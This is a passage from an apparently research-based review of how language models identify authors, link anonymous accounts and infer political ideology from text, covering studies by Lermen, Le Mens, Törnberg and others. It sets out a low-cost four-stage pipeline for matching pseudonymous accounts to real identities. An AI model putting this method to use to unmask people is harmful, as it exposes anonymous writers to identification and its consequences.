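Earlier in 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper described a much smaller test in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. She gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft about the television comedy *Servant of the People*, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Claude also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

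Piper used a private mode with the memory feature off. She got the same result through the programming interface, and a friend got it on his own computer. These checks make it unlikely that Claude found her name in her account details. She called some of its explanations "absolute nonsense", such as a claim that people in the effective altruism movement famously love the film she had reviewed. She thinks that Claude picks up habits of prose and then makes up a chain of deductions to explain its answer.

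Claude could not identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their real names. But when she gave it a friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, including Piper. She suggests that friends pick up one another's writing habits. A commenter on The Argument suggested instead that Claude's training data may have included Piper's earlier attempts at this test, so that it tends to name her whenever someone asks it to identify an author.

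The reader's theory fits the chat-group result quite well, and Piper's test can't rule it out. But it can't explain Desai and colleagues' results, because habitually guessing one well-known player wouldn't help with thousands of reviews by thousands of people.

Other people who repeated the test got mixed results. One reader at first got only wrong names, then realised that most came from a list of favourite writers in his own settings. After he deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time. Some fairly obscure bloggers reported that Claude recognised them from new text, but others found that it did so only when the topic revealed who they were. With the next version, Opus 4.8, some users got more refusals and worse guesses.

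These are anecdotes, and people with a startling result are more likely to post it. Some of the disagreement may also come from people using different products. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface.

### Matching accounts

A person who has never published under their own name may still have mentioned a former employer, a degree and an unusual hobby on an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) studies how well language models can use such details to link the account to a real identity or another account.

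In their first experiment, a model with web access tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew who the users were because all 338 had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles. The team removed names, links and other direct identifiers and gave the model a summary of what remained. It correctly identified 226 people (67%) and gave wrong names for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. For almost all the others it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so cost no longer offers anonymous users much protection.

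The web search made it difficult to tell how much of the work the model was doing, so Lermen and colleagues also built a system that compares a target with a fixed set of candidates. It has four stages:

1. Extract: a model turns each person's posts into a summary of facts, interests and opinions.
2. Search: the system finds the candidates whose summaries are most similar to the target's.
3. Reason: a model compares the closest candidates in detail and chooses one, or none.
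4. Calibrate: the system scores or ranks its chosen matches, so that whoever is using it can discard the doubtful ones.

Unlike stylometry, this approach depends mainly on what people say. In an invented example from the paper, two film reviews both mention the same actor, a fight on a rooftop and neon lighting. Many people might mention one of these details, but few would mention all three.

Lermen and colleagues tested the system on three tasks. In the first, it had to match a LinkedIn profile to the same person's Hacker News account. For the other two, they split each real Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts, by forum in one task and by date in the other, and had the system match them. The last column of the table shows results for a method they adapted from one that Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2008 to link anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles.

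| Task | Targets | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method, recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' earlier and later comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The 45.1% is impressive because the system had to find one account among 89,000 and could be wrong only once in every hundred names it gave. The comparison with 0.1% is less informative because, for this task, the older method worked from a list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers, and could not use anything else people had written. The first two stages of the new system reached 4.4% alone, so most of the improvement came from having a model compare the closest candidates.

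The results for film forums are much lower because the system received only users' opinions of films, and about half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places.

The models had probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit, so some of the success may come from memorized information about some of the people. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't be the whole explanation, because the system did better when its models reasoned for longer. Desai and colleagues' later results weaken this argument, since longer reasoning also helped Fable 5.2 recall accounts it had only weakly memorized.

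### People who didn't hide

The Hacker News users in these experiments had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably written more freely about their jobs and projects than people trying to stay anonymous. The edited profiles also still included their employers, universities, home towns and colleagues' names. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and that their recall figures may be too high.

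Their web-searching model did less well with some other groups. It identified 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit, again at 90% precision. It identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, but at only 72% precision.

The most realistic case involved scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The model gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists whose interviews discussed their past research. Lermen and colleagues judged nine correct and two wrong, but they had no official list of participants to check against.

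They argue that the rate of wrong guesses, unlike recall, should carry over to ordinary users, because there is no reason a cautious system would make more mistakes about them. Even if they are right, precision does not carry over, because it also depends on how many of the targets have a match.

### Targets with no match

In most of these experiments, every target had a true match among the candidates, which is often not the case in real searches. For example, a company might want to know which of its employees wrote each of 1,000 hostile posts, when most of the writers have never worked there.

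Suppose a system has 68% recall at 90% precision when all 1,000 targets have a match. It gives 680 right names and about 76 wrong ones. Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 targets have a match, and that the system still gives about 76 wrong names. At the same recall, it gives 68 right names, so its precision falls to about 47% even though the system hasn't changed.

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this. Let π be the share of targets that have a match, and R the system's recall on those targets. W is the share of those same targets for which it gives a wrong name, and F is the share of targets without a match for which it gives any name at all. Then:

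precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

With π = 0.1, R = 0.68 and both W and F at 0.076, the formula gives a precision of 47%. This may be too high, because it assumes that F equals W. When every target has a match, the system names 680 of 1,000 correctly and gives wrong names for 76 of the other 320, or 24%. If targets without a match resemble those 320, the system will give wrong names for 24% of them too, and precision will fall to 24%.

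When few targets have a true match, someone using the system can accept only its most confident matches, as Lermen and colleagues do in their analysis. They took their test with earlier and later comments and added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They then held precision at 90% and calculated how far recall would fall as true matches became rarer. For a version of the system without the final ranking stage, recall levelled off at about 9%, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

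The test is too small to support the calculation for the case where one in 10,000 targets has a match. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match, and the system would find nine of them. To keep its precision at 90%, it could give only one wrong name in the million. A test with 5,000 unmatched users can't measure an error rate that low. Even if the system gave no wrong names in that test, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would mean about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones.

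If one target in ten has a match, the same uncertainty matters much less. The system would find at least 9,000 of the 100,000 people with a match, and an error rate of 6 in 10,000 would add only about 540 wrong names.

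## Measuring stance and political ideology

Political scientists estimated political positions from text long before language models existed. They compare manifestos, speeches and social media posts to find where parties and politicians stand. Language models have made this work much cheaper. Because politicians' votes and party memberships are public, researchers can check some of the results against records that don't depend on anyone's reading of the text.

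### A conservative argument for a carbon tax

Suppose a Republican senator writes an article in favour of a carbon tax, arguing that it would let the government scrap environmental regulations and cut income tax. The article's stance on the tax is favourable, while its author's ideology is conservative and party is Republican. Support for a carbon tax is more common on the American left, so a model that infers the party from the stance will probably answer "Democrat". A model that identifies the senator and infers the stance from the party may rate the article as opposed to the tax.

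Stance, ideology and party are usually correlated, so a method can score well on one of them by measuring another. Each also needs its own benchmark. For stance, researchers usually ask people to read the text and judge its position. For ideology, they use voting records, expert surveys or readers' judgments. They can check party membership against public records.

### Wordscores and Wordfish

The older methods count words. To use Wordscores, which Laver, Benoit and Garry introduced in 2003, a researcher assigns positions to some reference texts, such as −1 for a left-wing manifesto and +1 for a right-wing one. Each word gets a score based on how often it appears in each reference text. If "enterprise" makes up 0.3% of the right-wing manifesto and 0.1% of the left-wing one, its score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The position of a new text is the average score of its words.

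Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the number of times word j appears in text i follows a formula:

log(expected count) = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

Here θᵢ is the text's position, αᵢ accounts for the text's length, ψⱼ for how common the word is, and βⱼ for how strongly the word's use depends on position. A computer finds the values that best fit all the word counts at once, and the researcher then has to work out what the resulting scale measures. If the texts differ mainly in topic, θ may reflect topic rather than ideology.

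Word counts also don't measure how strongly a text argues its position. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) compares a line from Marx's *Das Kapital*, in which capital is "vampire-like" and lives by sucking labour, with a Liberal Democrat promise to review the living wage. Both are pro-worker, but any reader can see that Marx's is far more radical.

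### Asking for a number

The simplest way to measure a text's political position with a language model is to ask the model where the text stands. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) gave models a tweet and asked where it stood on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The models could answer "NA" if the tweet had no political content. For longer texts, Le Mens and Gallego asked about each sentence and averaged the answers.

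They tested this on 900 tweets by members of the US Congress, all published after the original GPT-4's training data ended. As a benchmark, they had 597 people rate the tweets on the same scale without knowing who wrote them, which gave about 20 ratings per tweet. They dropped one tweet that nobody had placed on the scale.

The table, from a 2024 revision of the paper, shows how closely each method's scores correlated with the average human rating. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. The last two rows are for older kinds of classifier, which Le Mens and Gallego trained on about a million tweets to tell the parties apart.

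| Method | Tweets scored | All tweets | Democrats' tweets | Republicans' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 557 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 614 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 893 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 840 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| BERT classifier | 899 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 899 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The correlations within each party are much lower than the overall ones because a method can get a high overall correlation just by telling the parties apart. If the difference between the parties accounted for 80% of the variance in the ratings, a method that gave all Democrats' tweets one score and all Republicans' tweets another would have a correlation of 0.89 (the square root of 0.8). The correlations within parties are therefore better evidence that a model is measuring ideology. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation of 0.27 for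 Democrats' tweets suggests that it could barely distinguish moderate tweets from left-wing ones.

GPT-4o also skipped 342 of the tweets. This was reasonable, since human readers were much more likely to call those tweets non-political. But the BERT classifier had to score every tweet, so the table exaggerates GPT-4o's advantage. Llama 3 8B, a small model that scored nearly every tweet, was only slightly ahead of BERT overall, though it was further ahead within each party.

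Le Mens and Gallego also estimated the positions of 98 senators by averaging the scores of 100 tweets from each. They compared the results with DW-NOMINATE, a widely used scale that places legislators by how they vote. The best models' correlations with this scale were above 0.9. They were also above 0.9 for 18 British party manifestos, where the comparison was with political scientists' sentence-by-sentence ratings. The result for senators is stronger evidence, because a senator's votes don't depend on how anyone reads their tweets.

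Another of their tests measured stance in 36 speeches, in 10 languages, from a European Parliament debate about ending state subsidies for unprofitable coal mines. The prompt explained the proposal and the arguments on each side. A general left–right score would be a poor substitute for stance, since a left-wing speaker might defend the subsidies to protect miners' jobs or oppose them to reduce pollution. The best models' scores correlated highly with ratings by crowd workers (people paid online to do small tasks). This was also true separately among speakers who voted for the proposal and among those who voted against it, so the models did more than identify which side each speaker was on.

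### Comparing two politicians at a time

Another method is to ask a language model which of two politicians is more conservative, repeat the question for many pairs and turn the answers into a scale. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, did this with ChatGPT for the 102 US senators who served between 2019 and 2021. They asked about each of the 5,151 possible pairs three times.

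They converted the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank sports teams from the results of their matches. A senator "wins" a comparison if ChatGPT judges them the more conservative, and a tie counts as half a win for each. If λᵢ and λⱼ are the scores of senators i and j, then:

P(i is judged more conservative than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ))

If one senator's score is 2 and another's is 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. With equal scores it is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Only the gaps matter, so a researcher can set any one senator's score to zero. The researcher then uses a computer to find the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Wu and colleagues rescaled their published scores to run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 1 corresponds to 73% only for the original λ values.

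This is the probability that ChatGPT will give a certain answer, and that answer may be wrong. If ChatGPT's answers ranked all the senators without contradiction, ordinary estimation would make the gaps between senators infinitely large. Wu and colleagues used a version of the estimation that keeps the gaps finite, but when the answers are very consistent, the order of the senators is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

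The scores from ChatGPT's answers correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, 0.941 with a scale built from political activists' comparisons and 0.933 with one based on campaign donations. The correlation with DW-NOMINATE was 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Some of the disagreement comes from DW-NOMINATE itself. Bernie Sanders sometimes votes against the Democrats, which moves him towards the centre of that scale, although most observers would put him on the far left of the Senate. The ChatGPT scores rank him as the most liberal senator.

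Wu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT which senators were more likely to support gun control. The resulting scale put Sanders in the middle of the Democrats, which fits his caution on the subject as a senator from a state with many hunters. The scale also helped predict which Republicans voted for a gun safety bill in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended, even after controlling for each senator's DW-NOMINATE score. That analysis included only 45 senators, but it suggests that ChatGPT's answers reflected more than general ideology.

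ChatGPT received only the senators' names, parties and states in these comparisons, so the results show what it had learned about well-known people, not how well it can infer someone's politics from their writing. *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (2023) makes the same kind of comparison between texts. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that this takes about 20 times as many queries as rating each text once.

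### Guessing a party from one message

Researchers can also ask a model to choose from a list of labels. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) gave GPT-4 single messages by politicians and asked which of two parties each writer belonged to. The American test used 500 tweets from the two months before the 2020 election, half of them by Republicans.

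GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the majority answer of three researchers with relevant PhDs and 85.4% for the most common answer among ten crowd workers. The parties were on record, unlike the labels in the 2023 Reddit experiment, so this test could show that GPT-4 was more accurate than the human readers.

One tweet said that Down Syndrome Awareness Month helps people to appreciate the role of those with the condition. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat wrote it. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican". When asked for its reasons, it mentioned the party's opposition to abortion, though Törnberg warns that this may be a rationalisation. The tweet takes no stance on abortion or any other policy, so GPT-4 inferred the party from something else.

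A party label doesn't distinguish a moderate from an extremist. A text's political position can instead be estimated by labelling its sentences and counting the labels. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) uses a model to label each sentence of a manifesto as left, right or other, then calculates a left–right score from the labels. The usual formula subtracts the share of left-wing sentences from the share of right-wing ones. It ignores how extreme each sentence is, so Marx's comparison of capital to a vampire would count the same as a sentence about reviewing the living wage.

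### Manifestos and expert surveys

Benoit and colleagues ran a much larger validation on 235 manifestos in 21 languages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each summarised in English what every manifesto said about six issues, such as immigration and the environment. Each model then scored all three summaries for each issue from 1 to 7, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. The researchers averaged the resulting scores, of which there were up to 18 for each manifesto on each issue.

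For most issues, the averages correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with surveys in which political scientists rated the same parties. To estimate the highest correlation they could reasonably expect, Benoit and colleagues randomly split the experts in one survey into two groups and correlated the groups' average ratings. The result was usually about 0.90, which they treat as an upper limit. The real limit is probably a little higher, because each group had only half the experts. The standard correction for this raises 0.90 to 0.95.

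The correlation was lower for decentralisation, the transfer of power from national to regional or local government. Nearly every manifesto favoured it, but the experts thought the parties' views varied widely. The experts could use everything they knew about a party, including what its manifesto left out. On this issue, the manifestos' stance differed from the parties' reputations, and the models' scores were closer to the manifestos.

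When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, Claude and Gemini usually wrote that the manifesto took no position on it. GPT-4o was more likely to add that the manifesto's general ideology suggested one. Researchers who use GPT-4o will therefore have fewer missing values, but some of the stances it reports will be guesses from ideology. A model that guessed this way would get the senator's carbon tax article wrong.

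The method also works with current low-cost models. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated Le Mens and Gallego's tests on manifestos and speeches with three of them: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial system that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list. JEV's results on the manifestos were within the range of the models in the original study, but it did worse than GPT-4o on the speeches. GPT-6 Luna did better than JEV and cost less than two cents per thousand ratings. In the original study, scoring 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50 and the human ratings cost £1,626.

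### Reading the text or recognising the politician

A model asked to rate a text may rely partly on what it has learned about the writer. Manifestos usually name the party, and a senator's tweet may mention their state or a bill they sponsored. Removing names may not solve the problem, since Desai and colleagues found that recent models can recognise familiar writers from new text alone, and senators are more familiar than most people. Törnberg's American tweets were from 2020, so GPT-4 may have trained on some of them with the names attached. Le Mens and Gallego used tweets too recent for the original GPT-4 to have trained on, but a model could still recognise who wrote them.

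A model's background knowledge may help researchers who want the best estimate of a party's position. It is a problem if they want to know what a particular text argues, or whether a party has changed position, since a model that relies on the party's reputation will report the old one.

Benoit and colleagues give several reasons to think that their models didn't simply repeat expert survey results from their training data. The models scored newly written summaries on a different scale from the surveys', and were told to use only the summaries. The paper also quotes Gemini's statement that it wouldn't draw on the survey scores, but a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. The best argument is that the models' scores didn't match the surveys' on decentralisation. If the models had been repeating the surveys, they should have matched them on that issue too.

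This doesn't rule out a mixture of reading and recall on the other issues, because both lead to the same score when a manifesto matches its party's reputation. A direct test would be to give a model the same passage twice, attributed to a different party each time, and see whether its score changes. Another would be to test the model on more texts like the senator's article, in which the writer disagrees with most of their own side.

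### Political lean, prompts and versions

A model's own political lean could also affect its ratings, and a high correlation doesn't rule this out. If a model rates every text ten points too far to the right, its correlation with the benchmark doesn't change, so researchers need to compare the actual scores. Benoit and colleagues did this and found that the models' scores and the experts' were similarly distributed on four of the six issues. The exceptions were decentralisation and the environment, where the manifestos themselves leaned one way.

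In an earlier version of his study, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg (2023) found that GPT-4 guessed "Democrat" too often for a sample that was half Republican. The human experts had about the same bias and the crowd workers had a stronger one, which suggests that the tweets were at least partly responsible. Perhaps Republicans' friendly, non-political messages sound like Democrats' to most readers. A model's ratings may also shift towards the politics of the person asking if the prompt reveals them.

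Small changes to a prompt usually made little difference in these studies. Benoit and colleagues tried nine wordings of their scoring prompt and concluded that the choice wasn't critical. Le Mens and Gallego got similar results for manifestos with and without definitions of left and right. But when Wu and colleagues asked which of two Republicans was "more liberal", ChatGPT often answered that neither was, so they had to ask which was "more conservative" instead.

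The choice of model matters much more. On Le Mens and Gallego's tweets, the smallest Llama 2 model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the human ratings. Even two copies of the same model can differ, as when Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.71 through its developer's online service and 0.78 as a compressed copy on the researchers' laptop, although the two copies skipped different numbers of tweets.

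Companies also change and withdraw their models. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) reports that nobody can reproduce an earlier study of US government agencies, because it used an unknown version of GPT-4 that may no longer exist. Researchers can avoid this by keeping their own copy of an open-weight model.

### Other countries and ordinary people

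Törnberg repeated his test in ten other countries. GPT-4 was more accurate than the two older types of classifier in all of them, but less accurate than it was in the US. It did worst in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter mostly write about their personal lives. GPT-4 did better in Turkey and Poland than in the United Kingdom, so language doesn't fully explain the differences. Accuracy may also be lower in countries with many parties because politically close parties sound alike.

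Törnberg used only the two largest parties in each country, so his results may not apply to small ones. Expert surveys are also a less reliable benchmark for small parties, which a model is likely to know least about. In a survey of British parties in the early 2000s, at least 54 of the 58 experts scored the Conservatives on each issue, but only 29 scored Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, on immigration.

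Political ideology is even harder to measure in ordinary people than in politicians, because politicians write partly to show where they stand, while most other people write about politics only occasionally. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested the model it used, Llama 3.3 70B, on statements with a known political lean. The model was right 98% of the time on paired left-wing and right-wing statements, and 84.5% of the time on statements from a survey of Harris and Trump supporters. Both tests used clear statements of opinion, which are easier to classify than everyday posts.

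*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared a model's ideology scores for ordinary social media users with two older measures. The correlation was 0.129 with a measure based on partisan vocabulary and 0.089 with one based on which politicians people mention. According to the study, such methods work only for the roughly 14% of users who write in openly partisan language, while the model scores everyone. The low correlations therefore don't establish whether the model's scores are accurate.

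### Correcting for labelling errors

Political scientists usually use the labels to answer a further question, such as whether rural politicians are less supportive of a policy than urban ones. Even a small error rate in the labels can distort the answer.

Suppose a researcher collects 5,000 posts about a carbon tax by rural politicians and 5,000 by urban ones, and 30% of the posts in each group support the tax. A model labels all the urban posts correctly, but it labels a third of the supportive rural posts as opposed because the politicians who wrote them sound conservative. It makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 posts, so its accuracy is 95%. But its labels show 30% support in the urban posts and 20% in the rural ones, even though the true rates are equal.

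More data won't help, because the model will keep making the same mistake. Errors that are equally common in both groups instead shrink the measured difference between them. If a model gives 10% of all posts the wrong label at random, a real difference of 20 points will appear as 16.

The researcher can correct the labels by coding a random sample by hand. Suppose they read 500 of the rural posts and find that 30% support the tax, while the model's labels for the same 500 posts give 20%. The model's figure is ten points too low, so they add ten points to its result for all 5,000 posts:

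corrected share = 20% + (30% − 20%) = 30%

They could also ignore the model and use only the 500 hand-coded posts. But sampling error would typically put that estimate off by about 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 points for the corrected estimate, so the model's labels are useful even though they are biased.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) extends this idea to regression, the standard method for estimating how an outcome depends on several factors at once. It replaces each of the model's labels with a corrected value:

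corrected label = model's label + (R / π) × (hand label − model's label)

R is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing that text for hand coding. With π = 0.1, each error found by hand coding counts ten times, to account for the nine out of ten texts that nobody checked. In tests on 18 classification tasks, this method had little bias, and its margins of error were about as reliable as they should be.

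The researcher must choose the sample at random, with known probabilities. If they check only the posts that look difficult and treat them as typical, they will overestimate the model's error rate. The hand labels also have to be right. If the person reading the senator's article makes the same assumption as the model and marks it as opposed to the tax, the two labels will match, leaving no difference to correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses mistakes in the hand labels.

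## Whether the models do better than simple counts of words and style

Researchers identified and profiled writers by counting words decades before language models existed. If a program that counts pronouns can guess a writer's sex as well as GPT-4 can, we learn little about language models from GPT-4's high score on that task. To find out what the models add, researchers have to run both methods on the same texts.

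### Function words and Burrows's Delta

Function words are common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but". Writers need them whatever the subject and rarely think about them, so how often they use them depends more on habit than on topic. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used function words to study the disputed *Federalist Papers* and concluded that James Madison had written them.

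Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, is a simple way to compare these frequencies. A researcher first standardises them so that "the" doesn't outweigh rarer words. They take a word's frequency in a text, subtract its average frequency across a collection of texts, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies between texts. If "the" makes up 6.3% of a text, and its average is 6% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, its standardised frequency is 0.3.

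Delta is the average difference between two sets of standardised frequencies, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative. For n words, where z is a standardised frequency:

Delta = (1/n) × sum over all words of |z(disputed text) − z(author)|

This example uses invented numbers for three words and two candidate authors:

| Word | Disputed text | Author A | Author B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
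|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| of | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| but | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average (Delta) | | | | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Author A is much closer, so A is the more likely author by Delta. In practice, researchers use a hundred or more words. One candidate is always the closest, even if somebody else wrote the text, so researchers also have to decide how close a candidate must be to count as a match.

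### Character n-grams and style embeddings

A character n-gram is a run of n characters. The three-character n-grams in "the cat" are "the", "he ", "e c", " ca" and "cat". Counts of these sequences reflect spelling, punctuation and word endings as well as whole short words. Researchers often weight the counts with TF-IDF, which reduces the influence of sequences that appear in most texts. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each sequence from labelled examples and adds up the weighted counts. If the total is high, the classifier might label the text "author A" or "female".

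A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. Developers train the network on many pairs of texts, adjusting it so that texts by the same person get similar lists and texts by different people get different ones. Unlike Delta, the network learns from this training which features to measure, and it can then compare texts by authors who were not in the training data.

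Style embeddings can also pick up what people write about. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, describe several attempts to prevent this. Some developers train on pairs of texts by different people in the same conversation, so that the model can't use the subject to tell the writers apart. Others hide some of the content words or use paraphrases that differ only in style. It isn't clear that style and content can be fully separated. The paper cites a study which found that many features that were supposed to be independent of topic vary with it.

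### Accuracy and kinds of evidence

A language model could be more accurate than counts of words and style because it measures style better, or because it draws on facts about the world, such as where drivers make hook turns. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model uses a different kind of evidence. A model could also be less accurate overall and still use clues that word counts don't capture.

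An n-gram classifier can learn to associate "hook turn" with Melbourne only if enough labelled writers mention it. A language model can learn the connection from an encyclopedia article or a travel guide, without any labelled writers. This advantage should matter most for attributes such as location and occupation, where thousands of clues each appear rarely. It should matter less for sex, because a moderate number of labelled writers will supply plenty of examples of "my wife" and "my husband".

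### What a fair comparison needs

Topic can badly distort a test of writing style, because people return to the same subjects. Suppose half the pairs of texts in a test are by the same author, and the two texts share a topic in 80% of those pairs but in only 10% of the others. A program that answers "same author" whenever the topics match will be right on 80% of the same-author pairs and 90% of the different-author pairs, or 85% overall, without measuring style. If all the pairs shared a topic, its accuracy would be 50%.

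Topic is a confounder only if the researcher wants to study style. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous account can use an unusual interest in beekeeping as evidence. Controlling for topic also removes some of the content that a language model can use its general knowledge to interpret. A topic-controlled test may therefore understate how useful the model would be to an investigator.

A fair test also needs authors whom the trained systems haven't seen. Otherwise a classifier meant to detect sex may recognise a particular person and repeat the label it learned for them. The labels should come from a record such as an account name or a survey answer, not from a reader's impression. All the methods should have access to the same training examples. The texts should be newer than the language model's training data, because memorised answers would give the model an advantage that an n-gram classifier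 can't have.

None of the comparisons below clearly meets all of these conditions.

### Guessing sex and other attributes

PAN is a yearly competition in analysing the authorship of texts. In 2018 it included guessing the sex of Twitter users, with an English training set of 3,000 people and 100 tweets from each. The best system that used only English text was right 82.21% of the time. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Twitter accounts from the same dataset and reported that it was right 90.2% of the time, or for about 1,715 of 1,900 people. Half the people in the dataset were women, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

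An eight-point gap is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 1,900 people, and the competition's top three systems were within 1.2 points of one another. GPT-4 also had no labelled examples, while the competition systems had thousands. But Staab and colleagues could not get the competition's test set, so they sampled from its training set instead, and they acknowledge that the results are not directly comparable. They checked for memorised text only in the Reddit comments from their main experiment, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of the tweets. The competition systems were also five years older than GPT-4, and a classifier trained with the best methods of 2023 might have been stronger.

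In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), small trained classifiers also predicted personal traits from text more accurately than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. This was true for every trait and every kind of text tested. The datasets were already public, so Llama may have seen some of the test texts in pretraining. That would have helped Llama, so it can't explain why the classifiers did better.

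The two results are compatible, because GPT-4 is a much more capable model than Llama 3.1 8B. They also leave out most of the attributes in the Reddit experiment. A classifier would need labelled text from writers in every city and occupation it might have to name. A language model doesn't need this data, which makes it cheaper to use and lets it cover more attributes, but that doesn't establish that it would do better than a classifier with plenty of labelled data.

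### Deciding whether two texts share an author

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Hung, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Who Wrote it and Why?* that a language model could outperform the best existing methods if the prompt led it step by step through an analysis of style.

The best-controlled comparison so far gives more discouraging results for prompting. *GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) contains over 400,000 pairs of German texts from Reddit and Twitter, labelled using the usernames. No writer in the test data appeared in the training data. In one part of the collection, the two posts in each pair always came from different subject areas, such as cooking and politics. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the test sets.

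| Method | Training on the German pairs | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.83 |
| Multilingual style embedding | Only to set the decision threshold | 0.74 |
| German BERT, trained to compare texts | Yes | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, simply asked the question | Only to set the decision threshold | 0.66 |

Kiefer and colleagues also trained a classifier on character n-grams, and it did no better than the BERT system's 0.69. Gemma had the same training examples as these two methods, so its advantage over them is convincing. The style embedding came second even though its developers had not trained it on German.

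Llama 3.2's F1 score of 0.66 is no evidence that it did better than chance, though it may have. Half the pairs had the same author, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.67.

Kiefer and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger model, on 480 of the pairs without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Gemma beat it by 0.081 in F1 and by 3.1 percentage points in accuracy, which is about 15 pairs. F1 ignores correct answers of "no", so the larger gap in F1 suggests that GPT-5 answered "no" too often and missed more of the same-author pairs. Kiefer and colleagues didn't report the n-gram classifier's score on these 480 pairs, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5 beats simple counting.

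Fine-tuning helps only with enough examples. Gemma's F1 on a mixture of the data was still 0.79 after training on an eighth of the pairs, but it fell to 0.71 with 5,000 pairs and 0.52 with 2,500. With 5,000 pairs or fewer, the ready-made style embedding would have been the better choice. Gemma's advantage also shrank as texts got longer, and at about 1,000 words the other leading methods were almost as good.

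On average across the methods, F1 was 0.06 lower when the two posts came from different topical areas. Most methods therefore relied on topic to some extent, but the drop is small enough to suggest they also measured something else. But the topical areas were broad, so two posts from the same area could still be about different things.

### Searching a collection for the same author

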